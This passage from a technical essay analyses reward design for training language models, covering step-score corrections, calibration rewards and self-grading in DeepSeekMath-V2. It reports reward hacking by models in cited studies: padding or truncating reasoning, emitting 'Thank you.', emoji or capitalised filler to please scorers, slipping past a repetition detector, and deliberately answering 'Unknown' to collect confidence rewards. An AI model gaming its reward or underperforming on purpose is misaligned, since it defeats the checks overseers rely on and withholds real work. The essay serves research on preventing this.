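For their main runs they trained two of Google's Gemma models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, on maths problems. The better prover for both was the 2-billion-parameter model from before reinforcement learning, which both models soon overtook in training. They report that progress rewards raised accuracy by more than 7 percentage points over outcome rewards and reached the same accuracy in a sixth of the training rounds. Their appendix gives 6 points and a fifth of the rounds for the larger model. Three repeated runs gave accuracies between 25.7% and 25.9% for the smaller model and between 55.6% and 55.9%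 for the larger, so chance variation is unlikely to explain the gain.

In their implementation, scoring each step takes about ten times as much computation per batch. Even so, they estimate that the smaller model needed less than half the total computation to match the accuracy from outcome rewards.

In another experiment, which rewarded the chance of success itself, test accuracy soon fell while the training reward kept rising. With a strong prover, the model learned to open its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" in capitals, and it often went wrong after that. A strong prover is as likely to succeed after this line as before it, so the line received a high score without helping to solve the problem.

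The table of invented figures slightly oversimplifies the explanation. When a step's credit includes only its own score, subtracting the earlier chance of success makes no difference on average, since that chance is already fixed when the model chooses the step. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute the difference in practice to noise. Training uses a limited sample of steps, and if every sampled step gets a large positive score, the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever it happened to write.

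### Taking the lowest score

Another way to stop a long attempt from winning by its length is to use the minimum of its step scores instead of their sum, as Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) do in *Stop Summation*. The attempt with ten steps at 0.9 then scores 0.9, and the one with three perfect steps scores 1.0. Developers often use the minimum when they rank finished answers with a step scorer, and Cheng and colleagues argue that training should have the same objective.

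Their method, PURE, assigns the lowest score to the worst step and every step before it, and gives no credit to later steps. They implement this by multiplying each score *r* by a weight proportional to e^(−*r*/*T*), with the weights summing to 1. When *T* is close to zero, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score.

At the paper's setting of 0.1, some incentive to pad remains. A single step scoring 0.5 gives a weighted total of 0.50, but adding fifty steps that each score 0.9 raises it to about 0.69. The weighted total can never exceed the highest single score, so the gain from padding is limited, unlike with the sum.

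They tested this on about 8,000 maths problems with a scorer trained on human labels. They started from a 7-billion-parameter maths model that averaged 39.5% over five benchmarks. With summed scores, the run collapsed at training step 25, and the average was around 30% by step 80. With the minimum score, training stayed stable past step 200.

| Training reward | Average over five benchmarks |
|---|---|
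| None (starting model) | 39.5% |
| Right answers only | 48.3% |
| Lowest step score only | 49.3% |
| Lowest step score, plus right answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

The figures come from the best saved version of each run, so they overstate the final accuracy of any run that later got worse. Most of the lead in the last row comes from one benchmark of American school competition problems from 2023, where the combined reward reached 82.5% and each of the others reached 60.0%. On the remaining four benchmarks, all three training rewards average between 45% and 46%. The clearer benefit is faster training, since the runs with step scores matched the accuracy of the outcome-only run in about 30% of the training steps.

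According to the abstract of *Stop Summation*, summation is the main cause of reward hacking with step scorers. Cheng and colleagues describe three kinds of hacking but attribute only one to summation. In that one, the model plans but never solves the problem. The scorer gave planning lines higher scores than solution lines, and summing the scores widened the difference, so training made planning more likely and attempted solutions less likely.

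In another, the model put its entire solution into a single step. They traced this to how they had calculated the average they compared each attempt with. The calculation penalized attempts with more steps.

The remaining kind also appeared with the minimum. Cheng and colleagues saw it in all their experiments with step scores alone, in one run at around training step 270. The model began to reply with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The scorer judges each step using only the text up to that point, so it gives a harmless opening a high score even when no solution follows. When the reward is the minimum step score, a reply with only a harmless opening scores almost as well as a perfect attempt. The minimum removes the reward for writing more, but it also gives the model a reason to write less, because any line added to solve the problem might lower the score.

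Rewarding right answers on a tenth of the problems prevented this. But when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores, a run with the combined reward collapsed at training step 365. This was within five updates of the first long, repetitive answers that the answer checker marked as right. When they gave no reward to answers that a repetition detector flagged, the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

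### Clipping and subtracting

Gao and colleagues kept the sum and changed the scores. Their *clip* correction subtracts a threshold η from each score and turns anything above zero into zero:

min(score − η, 0).

No step can now earn a positive amount, so padding can't raise the total. With η at 0.95, three perfect steps earn 0 and ten steps at 0.9 lose 0.5. But the correction introduces its own bias towards short attempts. If a working check takes four steps that score 0.9 each, the model loses 0.2 by running it.

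Their *delta* correction rewards each step with its own score minus the score of the next step. The second-to-last step keeps its whole score, and the last step gets nothing because the outcome reward already covers it. When these rewards are added up, the later scores cancel, so the return is the first step's score plus the reward for a right answer. The model can therefore still gain by opening with a step that scores highly. If a right answer is worth 5 and a step's score is at most 1, the optimal policy could give up as much as 20 percentage points of accuracy for a higher-scoring first step, though that would take a very strange scorer.

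The return again does not fully determine what training favours. PPO, the training algorithm in these experiments, credits a step with the rewards from that step onwards. Under delta, these add up to the step's own score plus the outcome. The deduction for a high score falls on the previous step, which the model has already written. So training still favours a high score at every step, and a useless line that scores 0.18 more than a useful one outweighs 3.6 points of accuracy. Delta does remove the extra credit for having more steps to come, which caused the emoji.

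| Training reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.9% |
| Right answers only | 30.6% |
| With raw step scores (after one pass) | 11.2% |
| With clip | 30.3% |
| With delta | 30.7% |
| With clip, then delta | 31.4% |

Both corrections prevented the collapse but added little else. The best version beat rewarding right answers alone by less than a point. Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison on other models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and the combined correction nearly always helped. The strongest models improved least over their starting versions when each gave its single most likely answer. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, accuracy on MATH rose from 83.3% to 83.4%.

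### An audit of 84,000 attempts

In *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026) tested such corrections on VersaPRM, a dataset of about 84,000 existing attempts at 5,750 questions from many subjects. The dataset marks each attempt as right or wrong and labels each line of reasoning 1 for good or −1 for poor. They added these labels to the outcome reward and identified the attempt with the highest total for each question. They then repeated this with delta and with two corrections of their own, GRM and ADOPS.

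| Reward | Right, top score | Right, lower score | Wrong, lower score | Wrong, tied for top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.4% | 44.8% | 44.6% | 3.2% |
| Delta | 51.6% | 0.6% | 34.2% | 13.5% |
| GRM | 52.2% | 0% | 47.8% | 0% |
| ADOPS | 52.2% | 0% | 47.8% | 0% |

The percentages are shares of all attempts. The least worrying figure is the 44.8% of attempts that were right but did not get the top score. Each question has about 15 attempts, and roughly half of them are right. If their totals all differ, only one attempt can get the top score, so the other right attempts are counted in this column even when the top-scoring attempt is also right. In that case, a model that learned to write the top-scoring attempt would lose no accuracy, though it would probably write longer answers, since more good lines mean a higher total. The original reward therefore fails the strict test, under which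 every optimal policy must stay optimal, but this column doesn't show whether it fails the weaker test of accuracy.

Wrong attempts that get a top score are a better sign of trouble. Under the original reward, they make up 3.2% of all attempts and about 30% of those with a top score.

Part of delta's much higher 13.5% is harmless. Under delta, an attempt's total is the label of its first line plus the outcome. A right attempt with a good first line gets 2, a wrong attempt with a good first line gets 1, and a right attempt with a poor first line gets 0. A wrong attempt can therefore come top only if no right attempt at the same question starts with a good line. Any right attempts it beats are counted in the 0.6% column, so with 15 attempts per question, wrong winners that beat a right attempt can make up at most about 8% of all attempts. The rest of the 13.5% must come from questions that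 nobody got right, where many wrong attempts tie at 1 and no reward could have put a right answer on top.

The dataset can also understate the problem, because its attempts came from models that weren't rewarded for good labels. Training on the reward would push a model toward answers that score higher than any in the dataset, just as Gao and colleagues' model learned to output emoji. Forbes and colleagues trained no model, so their audit tests which existing answers a reward would favour, not what a model would learn from it.

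### Subtracting the average or levelling the winners

The language-model version of Generalized Reward Matching (GRM) subtracts an attempt's average line score from each line's score. If the lines score 1, 1 and −1, the average is 1/3 and the corrected scores are 2/3, 2/3 and −4/3. The corrected scores add up to zero for an attempt of any length, so the total reward is the outcome reward alone. This preserves the ranking of all policies, not only the best ones.

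Like any cancelling bonus, the line scores don't affect an algorithm that uses only an attempt's total. They do affect an algorithm that credits each line with the rewards from that line onwards, and their zero total doesn't determine what that algorithm learns. In the example, the second line is good, but its credit from the line scores is −2/3 because that credit includes the score of the poor third line. It would take a training run to find out whether this kind of credit helps or harms.

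ADOPS, or Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping, leaves most scores unchanged and adjusts them where a wrong attempt would win. It takes the highest sum of line scores that an optimal policy collects, which here is the highest sum among the right attempts, and raises every right attempt's sum to that level. If a wrong attempt's total would match or exceed the right attempts' new total, ADOPS lowers it to just below that total. Suppose the line scores add up to 2 and 5 for two right attempts and to 9 for a wrong one. With 1 point for a right answer, both right attempts end up with 6 and the wrong one with slightly less than 6.

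No wrong attempt can score highest, and Forbes and colleagues prove that the optimal policies remain optimal. As with the gated bonuses, though, ranking attempts differs from ranking policies when the model's answer is uncertain.

Suppose one way of working is right 75% of the time, and its wrong attempts earn only 1 point from their lines. Another is right 60% of the time, and its wrong attempts are long and plausible enough to reach the ceiling. On the example's scale, the more accurate way averages 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 1 = 4.75, and the less accurate one averages almost 6. GRM would give them 0.75 and 0.60. The audit scores the two corrections identically because it compares single attempts, which cannot show this difference.

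### Step rewards learned from whole attempts

A designer can also get step scores without labelling any steps. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Process Reward Leanning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, do this for agents, models that act over many turns in an environment such as a simulated web shop. Their method, OPRL, trains a second language model on pairs of attempts, one better than the other, so that it gives the better attempt a relatively higher probability. The reward for a step is then

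β log(probability under the second model / probability under the agent's previous version),

with β at 0.05. It is positive when the second model finds the step more likely than the agent did. Both models keep learning from fresh attempts throughout training. The rewards are called implicit because nobody ever scores a step directly.

Liu and colleagues claim that these rewards, too, preserve the optimal policies. The sum of the logarithms over an attempt is the logarithm of the whole attempt's relative probability. If the second model fits the preferences perfectly, this sum equals the underlying quality of the attempt plus a constant specific to the task. Liu and colleagues assume this perfect fit, and also that the agent has not changed from its previous version. Real training satisfies neither assumption exactly.

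A larger difficulty, which also affects progress rewards, is that the theorem is about the sum, and OPRL doesn't use the sum. OPRL subtracts the average reward over all steps in the group of attempts from each step's reward, divides the difference by the spread of those rewards, and adds the result to that step's credit for the outcome. A step gets no credit for the implicit rewards of later steps, so the theorem doesn't show that OPRL leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

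Even so, the agent completed 86.5% of its tasks over three runs in the web shop, compared with 77.4% for the same algorithm with outcome rewards alone. In a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets, the figures were 91.7% and 86.3%. Episodes grew shorter during training, so the agent was evidently not padding them to collect step rewards.

In another comparison, with a single run each, Liu and colleagues added the step rewards directly to the outcome reward before calculating any credit. This agent completed 81.3% of the web-shop tasks, compared with 76.6% for outcomes alone and 89.1% for the full method. In the puzzle game, the figures were 88.3%, 85.9% and 93.0% respectively. Most of the full method's gain over outcomes alone came from crediting the steps separately, which the theorem does not cover.

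## Payments for an accurate verdict on one's own answer

A designer can reward a model for correctly judging its own answer, instead of using a separate process reward model to judge its reasoning. A flat bonus for checking rewards even empty checks, but an empty check can't make the model's verdict more accurate because it gives the model no information about its answer. The reward for an accurate verdict doesn't cancel out over the attempt, since a model that judges itself well receives more than one that judges itself badly. It can still leave the model's choice of answer unchanged if it is small enough.

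The limit matters because bad answers are easy to judge. A model that answers a geometry question with an unrelated word can be certain that the answer is wrong.

### A verdict of right or wrong

Suppose a right answer earns 1, and the model then declares its answer right or wrong and earns *w* if the declaration is true. (Abbasloo and Cheng also rewarded a verdict, but on a challenger's answer.) Let *p* be the chance that the answer is right, given everything the model has written. The model does best to declare whichever is likelier, so its best expected return is

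*p* + *w* · max(*p*, 1 − *p*).

When *p* is above ½, the expected return is (1 + *w*)*p*, which rises with *p* for any *w*. When *p* is below ½, it is *w* + (1 − *w*)*p*, which rises with *p* only if *w* is less than 1. So if *w* is below 1, an answer more likely to be right always earns more. If *w* is above 1, improving a poor answer can lower the return, because the model's verdict that the answer is wrong becomes less likely to be accurate, and this loses more reward than the better answer gains.

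The table applies this to the hard question of the invented example.

| What the model does | Chance of being right | Return at *w* = 0.5 | Return at *w* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working check, declares "right" | 75% | 1.125 | 2.25 |
| Direct answer, declares "right" | 60% | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| Deliberately wrong answer, declares "wrong" | 0% | 0.50 | 2.00 |

At *w* = 2 the working check is still best, but a model that has not learned to run one can earn more by failing on purpose than by answering directly. This happens whenever its best chance of being right is below *w*/(1 + *w*), here two thirds. If its best answer is right only 40% of the time, an honest attempt that it then calls wrong earns 0.4 + 2 × 0.6 = 1.6 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer that it calls wrong earns 2.

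Comparing what a right answer and a wrong answer earn after the same verdict gives the limit on *w*. After the verdict "wrong", a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns *w*, so if *w* is above 1, the model earns more when its answer is wrong.

### Ways of working that are easy to judge

This condition covers the choice of answer after the model has reasoned, but only partly covers the choice of how to reason. Suppose one method is right 60% of the time but gives no indication of when, and another is right 50% of the time but always shows whether it has succeeded. At *w* = 0.5, the first earns 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.90 and the second earns 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.00. The optimal policy therefore uses the second method, which lowers accuracy by ten percentage points but gives a better verdict. The loss of accuracy can never exceed *w*/2, because a model that can't tell when it is right still gets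 at least half its verdicts right.

The same effect gives the model a reason to run real checks even when they don't change its answer. On the easy question, if the model declares every direct answer "right", its verdicts are true 95% of the time. If it instead runs a check that flags 80% of the wrong answers and 2% of the right ones, and declares the flagged answers "wrong" without changing them, its verdicts are true about 97% of the time. This improvement doesn't increase an outcome-only reward, because the answers stay the same.

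### Stated confidence

A model can also state its confidence as a number *q* between 0 and 1. A common penalty is λ times the squared gap between *q* and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared gap averages

(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The model's choice of *q* affects only the first term, which is zero when *q* = *p*, so honest reporting is optimal for any given answer. A score with this property is a *proper scoring rule*. This one is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts.

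If a right answer earns 1, the best return is *p* − λ*p*(1 − *p*). The penalty, λ*p*(1 − *p*), is zero when success or failure is certain. The slope of the return is 1 − λ + 2λ*p*, which is smallest at *p* = 0, where it equals 1 − λ, so the return rises with *p* throughout if λ is at most 1. At λ = 1 the return is *p*².

| Chance of being right | Squared error, λ = 1 | Squared error, λ = 2 | Logarithmic score |
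|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

At λ = 2 and *p* = 0.3, the best honest return is 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0, so the model does better by giving the wrong answer. The same is true at this λ for any *p* below 0.5.

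The logarithmic score in the last column, which is also proper, adds ln *q* for a right answer and ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. At *p* = 0.2, an honest attempt earns 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.8 ln 0.8, or about −0.30. At a stated confidence of 1%, a right answer earns −3.6 and a wrong one −0.01. No fixed reward for right answers removes the problem entirely, because the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero.

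*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) connects the safe scores to a kind of quiz proposed by Kalai and colleagues. A right answer earns 1, skipping earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*), so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above the threshold *t*. A model that states a confidence of 0.7 has in effect answered every quiz with a threshold below 0.7 and skipped the others. The squared-error reward at λ = 1 is a weighted average of the scores on all these quizzes, with more weight on the low thresholds. A better chance of being right never lowers the expected score on any of the quizzes, so it can't lower the average.

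The wider theory treats the model as a hired consultant. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies an expert who recommends a course of action and forecasts its result. If the client pays only for the forecast, the expert does best to recommend an action whose result is easy to predict, even one that is certain to fail. The paper shows that to avoid this, the payment for any given forecast must be a straight-line function of how good the result is, and the line must not slope downwards. When the result can only be right or wrong, any two payments lie on a straight line, so the only remaining condition is the quick test, that a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one given the same forecast.

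### Training with the squared-error reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models with exactly this reward at λ = 1 and called the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Their theorem has two parts. For any answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the chance of being right, and among answers with honest confidence, it is highest for the answer most likely to be right. They extend it to any proper scoring rule for which the gap between the penalties for right and wrong answers is bounded, if the reward for a right answer is large enough. (The printed proof has some wrong signs, which don't affect the result.)

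The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence. One training set was HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. For some questions, the researchers removed one or both of these paragraphs, which made the questions much harder to answer from the text. The other training set contained 15,000 maths problems. To measure calibration, they sorted answers into ten bands by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. The table compares RLCR with training that rewards only correct answers.

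| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy, right answers only | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error, right answers only | Calibration error, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six unfamiliar sets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Maths | Maths | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Maths | Five unfamiliar sets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

On familiar tasks the model became far better calibrated with almost no loss of accuracy, as the theorem gave reason to hope. But a model that gave 62% confidence to every HotpotQA answer would have a calibration error near zero, even though its confidence would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A second measure tests for that distinction by taking the probability that a right answer gets a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. On HotpotQA, RLCR scored 0.69 and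 the model rewarded only for right answers scored 0.50. RLCR had therefore learned to recognize some of its mistakes, but it still often missed them.

Most of RLCR's improvement in calibration came from rewarding accurate confidence, though writing an uncertainty analysis also helped. When Damani and colleagues told the model rewarded only for correct answers to write the same analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and it used 113 tokens per response instead of 249.

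A designer can also leave the model's reward unchanged and train another model to estimate confidence in the first model's answers. The classifiers that Damani and colleagues trained this way did nearly as well as RLCR on HotpotQA, with errors of 0.07 and 0.09, and matched it on maths. However, this approach requires a second large model, and the classifiers had higher errors than RLCR on unfamiliar tasks.

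### When the weight is too high

Unlike Damani and colleagues, Tan and colleagues showed models failing on purpose. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with several rewards and divided the test questions by difficulty. The fact questions in the table are from their version of HotpotQA, which has paragraphs removed, and DeepMath and BigMath are maths datasets.

| Reward | Fact questions, easy | Fact questions, hard | DeepMath, hard | BigMath, hard |
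|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 41.9% | 32.3% |
| With squared error, λ = 1 | 63.2% | 20.3% | 39.8% | 31.2% |
| With squared error, λ = 2 | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| With logarithmic score | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Squared error alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

By the end of training, models trained with the faulty rewards sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On the fact questions, the harm closely matched the derivation. Doubling λ cut accuracy by more than half on hard questions and by about a sixth on easy ones. The logarithmic score did more harm, since it gives failing a higher expected reward than trying when the chance of success is anywhere up to 65%.

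The maths results match the optimal policy less closely. Accuracy on BigMath's hard questions barely fell at λ = 2, although the model got only a third of them right. That average could combine questions the model nearly always solves with others it nearly always fails, and giving up on the second group would barely lower accuracy. On DeepMath, accuracy fell to zero even on easy questions, where it had been 53%. An optimal policy would have kept answering the questions it could solve more than half the time. Overconfidence early in training may be part of the reason. At λ = 2, a model that always states a confidence of 1 has an expected reward of 3*p* − 2, where *p* is its chance of being right. Until it learns to state its confidence accurately, it therefore does better by giving up on any question it has less than a two-thirds chance of solving. Tan and colleagues leave the exact conditions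 for future work.

The logarithmic score did work once a right answer was worth about 5.3 times as much relative to the penalty. Failing on purpose then raises the expected reward only on questions that the model has less than about a 1.3% chance of getting right, and accuracy stayed close to that of training on right answers alone.

A designer of a medical assistant might prefer "Unknown" to a guess with a 30% chance of being right, and λ = 2 in effect sets the threshold for abstaining at 50%. That designer would want the optimal policy to change, and could choose the threshold openly with a quiz like the one above. A designer who wants every question attempted should keep λ at or below 1.

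### Accuracy costs and unfamiliar tasks

Even at λ = 1, accuracy losses were larger in later experiments than in those of Damani and colleagues. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) retrained three models on maths with RLCR. All three were less accurate than when trained by rewarding only right answers: 54.8% against 56.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, 66.0% against 66.6% for Qwen3-8B, and 52.1% against 59.5% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

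The theorem doesn't rule out such losses, because it covers only the optimal policy, not how training reaches it. The shape of the return may contribute to them. At λ = 1 the best return is *p*², which is almost flat near zero, so raising the chance of success on a very hard question from 3% to 6% adds 0.0027 to the return instead of 0.03. At λ = 0.5 it would add about 0.016. This gives designers worried about hard questions a reason to keep λ well below the limit.

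*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation. It proves that in an overconfident model, the update that most improves accuracy and the update that most improves calibration point in opposing directions. The proof assumes that the accuracy the confidence should match is fixed, but an overconfident model also narrows the gap between the two by becoming more accurate. The conflict is therefore probably weaker than the theorem suggests. The theorem also concerns single updates, so it doesn't contradict Damani and colleagues' result about the optimum.

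Ma and colleagues instead reward the reasoning only for a correct answer and the stated confidence only for its accuracy. This also removes the incentive to fail on purpose, whatever the weight on the confidence reward, because the tokens that determine the answer get no reward for making it easy to judge. Rewarding each draft separately protected SCoRe's first drafts in the same way. Ma and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B trained this way matched the accuracy of outcome-only training on five maths benchmarks, with a 4.3% lead over RLCR, while calibration error fell from 0.435 in the original model to 0.128.

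*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that rewarding self-verification alone produced a model about as good at solving problems as one trained to solve them. In Tan and colleagues' runs, rewarding only accurate confidence destroyed accuracy. Separate credit may also explain this difference, since the model in Tan and colleagues' runs could raise its score by choosing what to answer.

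None of this guarantees honest confidence on tasks outside the training set. Damani and colleagues report errors of 0.21 and 0.25, meaning that stated confidence was off by more than 20 percentage points on average, and they acknowledge that such errors are often high in absolute terms. Their models could also give high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. Lee and Lee's three RLCR models had errors between 0.20 and 0.28 on unfamiliar reasoning and fact questions, still much lower than the 0.48 to 0.53 of models rewarded only for right answers.

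Lee and Lee's own method lowers those errors to between 0.16 and 0.19. It has the model state a confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. The method penalises the model after a right answer if the two confidences differ, and after a wrong answer for having trusted its reasoning. These penalties make it optimal for the model to understate its confidence. If both had a weight of 1, a model with a 50% chance of being right would do best to state 40%. Since the models were overconfident on unfamiliar tasks, some of the improvement may come from this incentive to understate rather than from better judgement.

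### Proofs that the model grades itself

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest system to use such a reward, a DeepSeek model trained to write mathematical proofs. Proofs have no final number to compare with a reference, so a second model, the verifier, grades each proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound but has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. Before the proof writer was rewarded for judging its own proofs accurately, it tended to call them correct even when the verifier easily found faults.

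Shao and colleagues therefore had the writer follow each proof with an analysis of its faults and a grade of its own. For a response in the right format, the reward is

0.76*s* + 0.24(1 − |*s′* − *s*|)*m*,

where *s* is the verifier's grade, *s′* is the writer's own grade, and *m* is a mark for the quality of the analysis. The writer earns the second part for agreeing with the verifier, not for being right. If the verifier overlooks a fatal error and awards a 1, a writer that admits the error and grades itself 0 loses the whole 0.24.

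The reward is therefore only as good as the verifier. Mathematicians graded an initial set of proofs, and the verifier earned reward for matching their grades. But a verifier can give a flawed proof the right grade while inventing the flaws. To prevent this, the mathematicians also graded the verifier's analyses, and Shao and colleagues trained a "meta-verifier" on those grades to score whether the reported flaws were real and justified the grade. They multiplied the verifier's reward by this score. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades were no less accurate. The meta-verifier measured that rise, so some of it could reflect the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier scores highly.

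In the last two rounds of training, the models labelled new proofs without human help. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and a model then checked whether the reported faults were real. A proof received a low grade only if enough analyses with confirmed faults agreed on that grade, and a 1 only if no analysis found a real fault. Shao and colleagues found that these labels agreed well with expert judgement.

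With a lot of computation for searching and refining, the finished model solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. When it wrote 32 proofs of a problem and picked one by its own grades, the chosen proof scored well above the average. These results show that the model learned to grade itself usefully, but Shao and colleagues report no comparison run without the 0.24 reward for accurate self-grading, so they don't show how much that reward contributed.

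If proofs were only right or wrong and every analysis earned full marks, the weights would easily meet the condition derived above, since *w* = 0.24/0.76 ≈ 0.32, far below 1. A deliberately worthless proof with an honest grade of 0 would earn 0.24, while a serious attempt with a 10% chance of success, also graded 0, would earn 0.076 + 0.216 = 0.292 on average.

But analyses don't always earn full marks, and faults are harder to find in a serious attempt than in nonsense. If the analysis of the serious attempt averages half marks, the attempt's return falls to 0.184, and the worthless proof has the higher return.

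The half grade can also lead the optimal policy to choose a safe, slightly incomplete proof over a bolder one with a higher average grade, because the safe proof's grade is easier to predict. A proof certain to get 0.5, which the writer also grades 0.5, earns 0.38 for its grade and 0.24 for the accurate self-grade, or 0.62 in total. A bolder proof with a 60% chance of a 1 and a 40% chance of a 0 earns at most 0.456 + 0.144 = 0.60 on average.

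This reward favors a predictable half grade because it fails Oesterheld and Conitzer's straight-line condition. When the writer grades its own answer 0.5, its reward is 0.12, 0.62 or 0.88 for a verifier's grade of 0, 0.5 or 1. A straight line from 0.12 to 0.88 would give 0.50 in the middle, so the writer gets 0.12 more for a certain grade of 0.5 than for an even chance of 0 or 1. Switching to squared error alone would not help, because its reward for a middle grade is also above the straight line.

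One of their examples suggests a fix. If the writer reports the average grade it expects, *r*, and the verifier gives *s*, the payment is *rs* − *r*²/2. This is linear in *s*, and the writer does best by reporting the true average. The expected payment is then 0.125 for the safe proof and 0.18 for the bolder one. But the writer reports only an average, so a certain 0.5 and an even chance of 0 or 1 get the same report. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a payment that never distorts the choice of action cannot also give the writer a strict incentive to reveal anything about the action's results beyond their expected value.

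## Why a small or cancelling bonus can still change what is learned

The thresholds so far, such as the 0.03 that makes a working check worthwhile on the easy question, assume that training maximises expected return, but most language-model training does something slightly different. Developers penalise the model for changing too much, score each attempt only against others at the same question, and sometimes limit the credit a step gets for later rewards. Any of these can give a bonus more influence than its size suggests.

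### The penalty for drifting from the starting model

SCoRe's training subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model, and many other runs do the same. The penalty is the KL divergence multiplied by a weight β. Write π₀(*y*) for the probability that the starting model gives to a response *y*, π(*y*) for the probability under the new policy, and *r*(*y*) for the reward. Training then maximises the average of

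*r*(*y*) − β ln[π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)]

over the responses that the new policy writes. To find the best policy, define

π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) e^(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for *r*(*y*) and substituting it into the objective leaves

β ln *Z* − β × (KL divergence of π from π\*).

The first term does not depend on the new policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique optimum.

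Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, derive a special case. They consider a model that writes reasoning after seeing a hint of the answer, and an objective equal to the average log-probability of a correct answer minus the divergence from the reasoning written without the hint. The optimum is the unhinted reasoning, with each version re-weighted by its probability of leading to a correct answer. This is the formula above with β = 1 and the log-probability as the reward. (They train the hinted model itself with a different objective, which they chose to make training more stable.)

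A bonus *b* for every response that contains some behaviour multiplies the weight of those responses by e^(*b*/β) and leaves the others unchanged, so the odds of the behaviour are multiplied by the same factor. With a bonus of 0.05 and β at 0.01, the value used in SCoRe's second stage, the factor is e⁵, or about 148. Suppose the starting model adds an empty check to 1% of its answers. The check does not affect accuracy, so the optimal rate would stay at 1% without the bonus, but the bonus raises it to 60%.

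The effect depends on the size of the bonus relative to β. At β = 0.1 the same bonus raises the odds by only 65%, and at β = 0.01 a bonus of 0.001 raises them by 11%. Without the penalty, either bonus would make the optimal policy add an empty check every time, so the penalty softens the effect of very small bonuses.

The penalty also lets a bonus below the threshold change the optimal policy. Suppose that on the easy question the model can only choose between a direct answer and a working check, and that it starts out choosing each half the time. The check lowers the expected reward by 0.03, so at β = 0.01 the optimal policy checks about 5% of the time. Adding a bonus of 0.02, which would change nothing without the penalty, raises that rate to 27% and lowers accuracy by about two thirds of a percentage point.

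A strong penalty can also keep a useful behaviour rare. If the starting model runs a working check on 1% of its attempts at the hard question, the gain of 0.15 raises the optimal rate to only about 4% at β = 0.1. A bonus could offset the penalty, but it would have to be about 0.31 to bring the rate to 50%. Lowering β seems better, since a bonus that large would also reward any empty checks the detector missed.

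Adding the same constant to the reward for every response to a question has no effect, because it multiplies every weight by the same factor, and dividing by *Z* removes that factor. Bonuses that cancel over the attempt therefore do not change this optimum.

### Scores relative to the group

GRPO, the most common form of group-relative training, scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight attempts at a question are correct and four of them earn a bonus of 0.05. The rewards are 1.05 and 1.00, the average is 1.025 and the standard deviation is 0.025, so attempts with the bonus score +1 and those without it score −1. A bonus of 0.001 produces the same scores, because the standard deviation shrinks to 0.0005.

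When half the attempts in a group are right, most of the spread in rewards comes from differences in correctness. The table covers the case where half of the right attempts and half of the wrong ones contain the behaviour.

| Group of eight | Bonus | Score gap, with and without the behaviour | Score gap, right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 0.05 | 2 | none |
| All right | 0.001 | 2 | none |
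| Half right | 0.05 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Half right | 0.001 | 0.002 | 2 |

In a group where every answer is right, a bonus of a thousandth of a point therefore counts as much as being right does in a mixed group. As the model improves, more of its groups are entirely right, so the influence of the bonus grows during training even though its size stays the same. (Most software adds a tiny constant to the divisor, which weakens the effect only for bonuses not much larger than that constant.)

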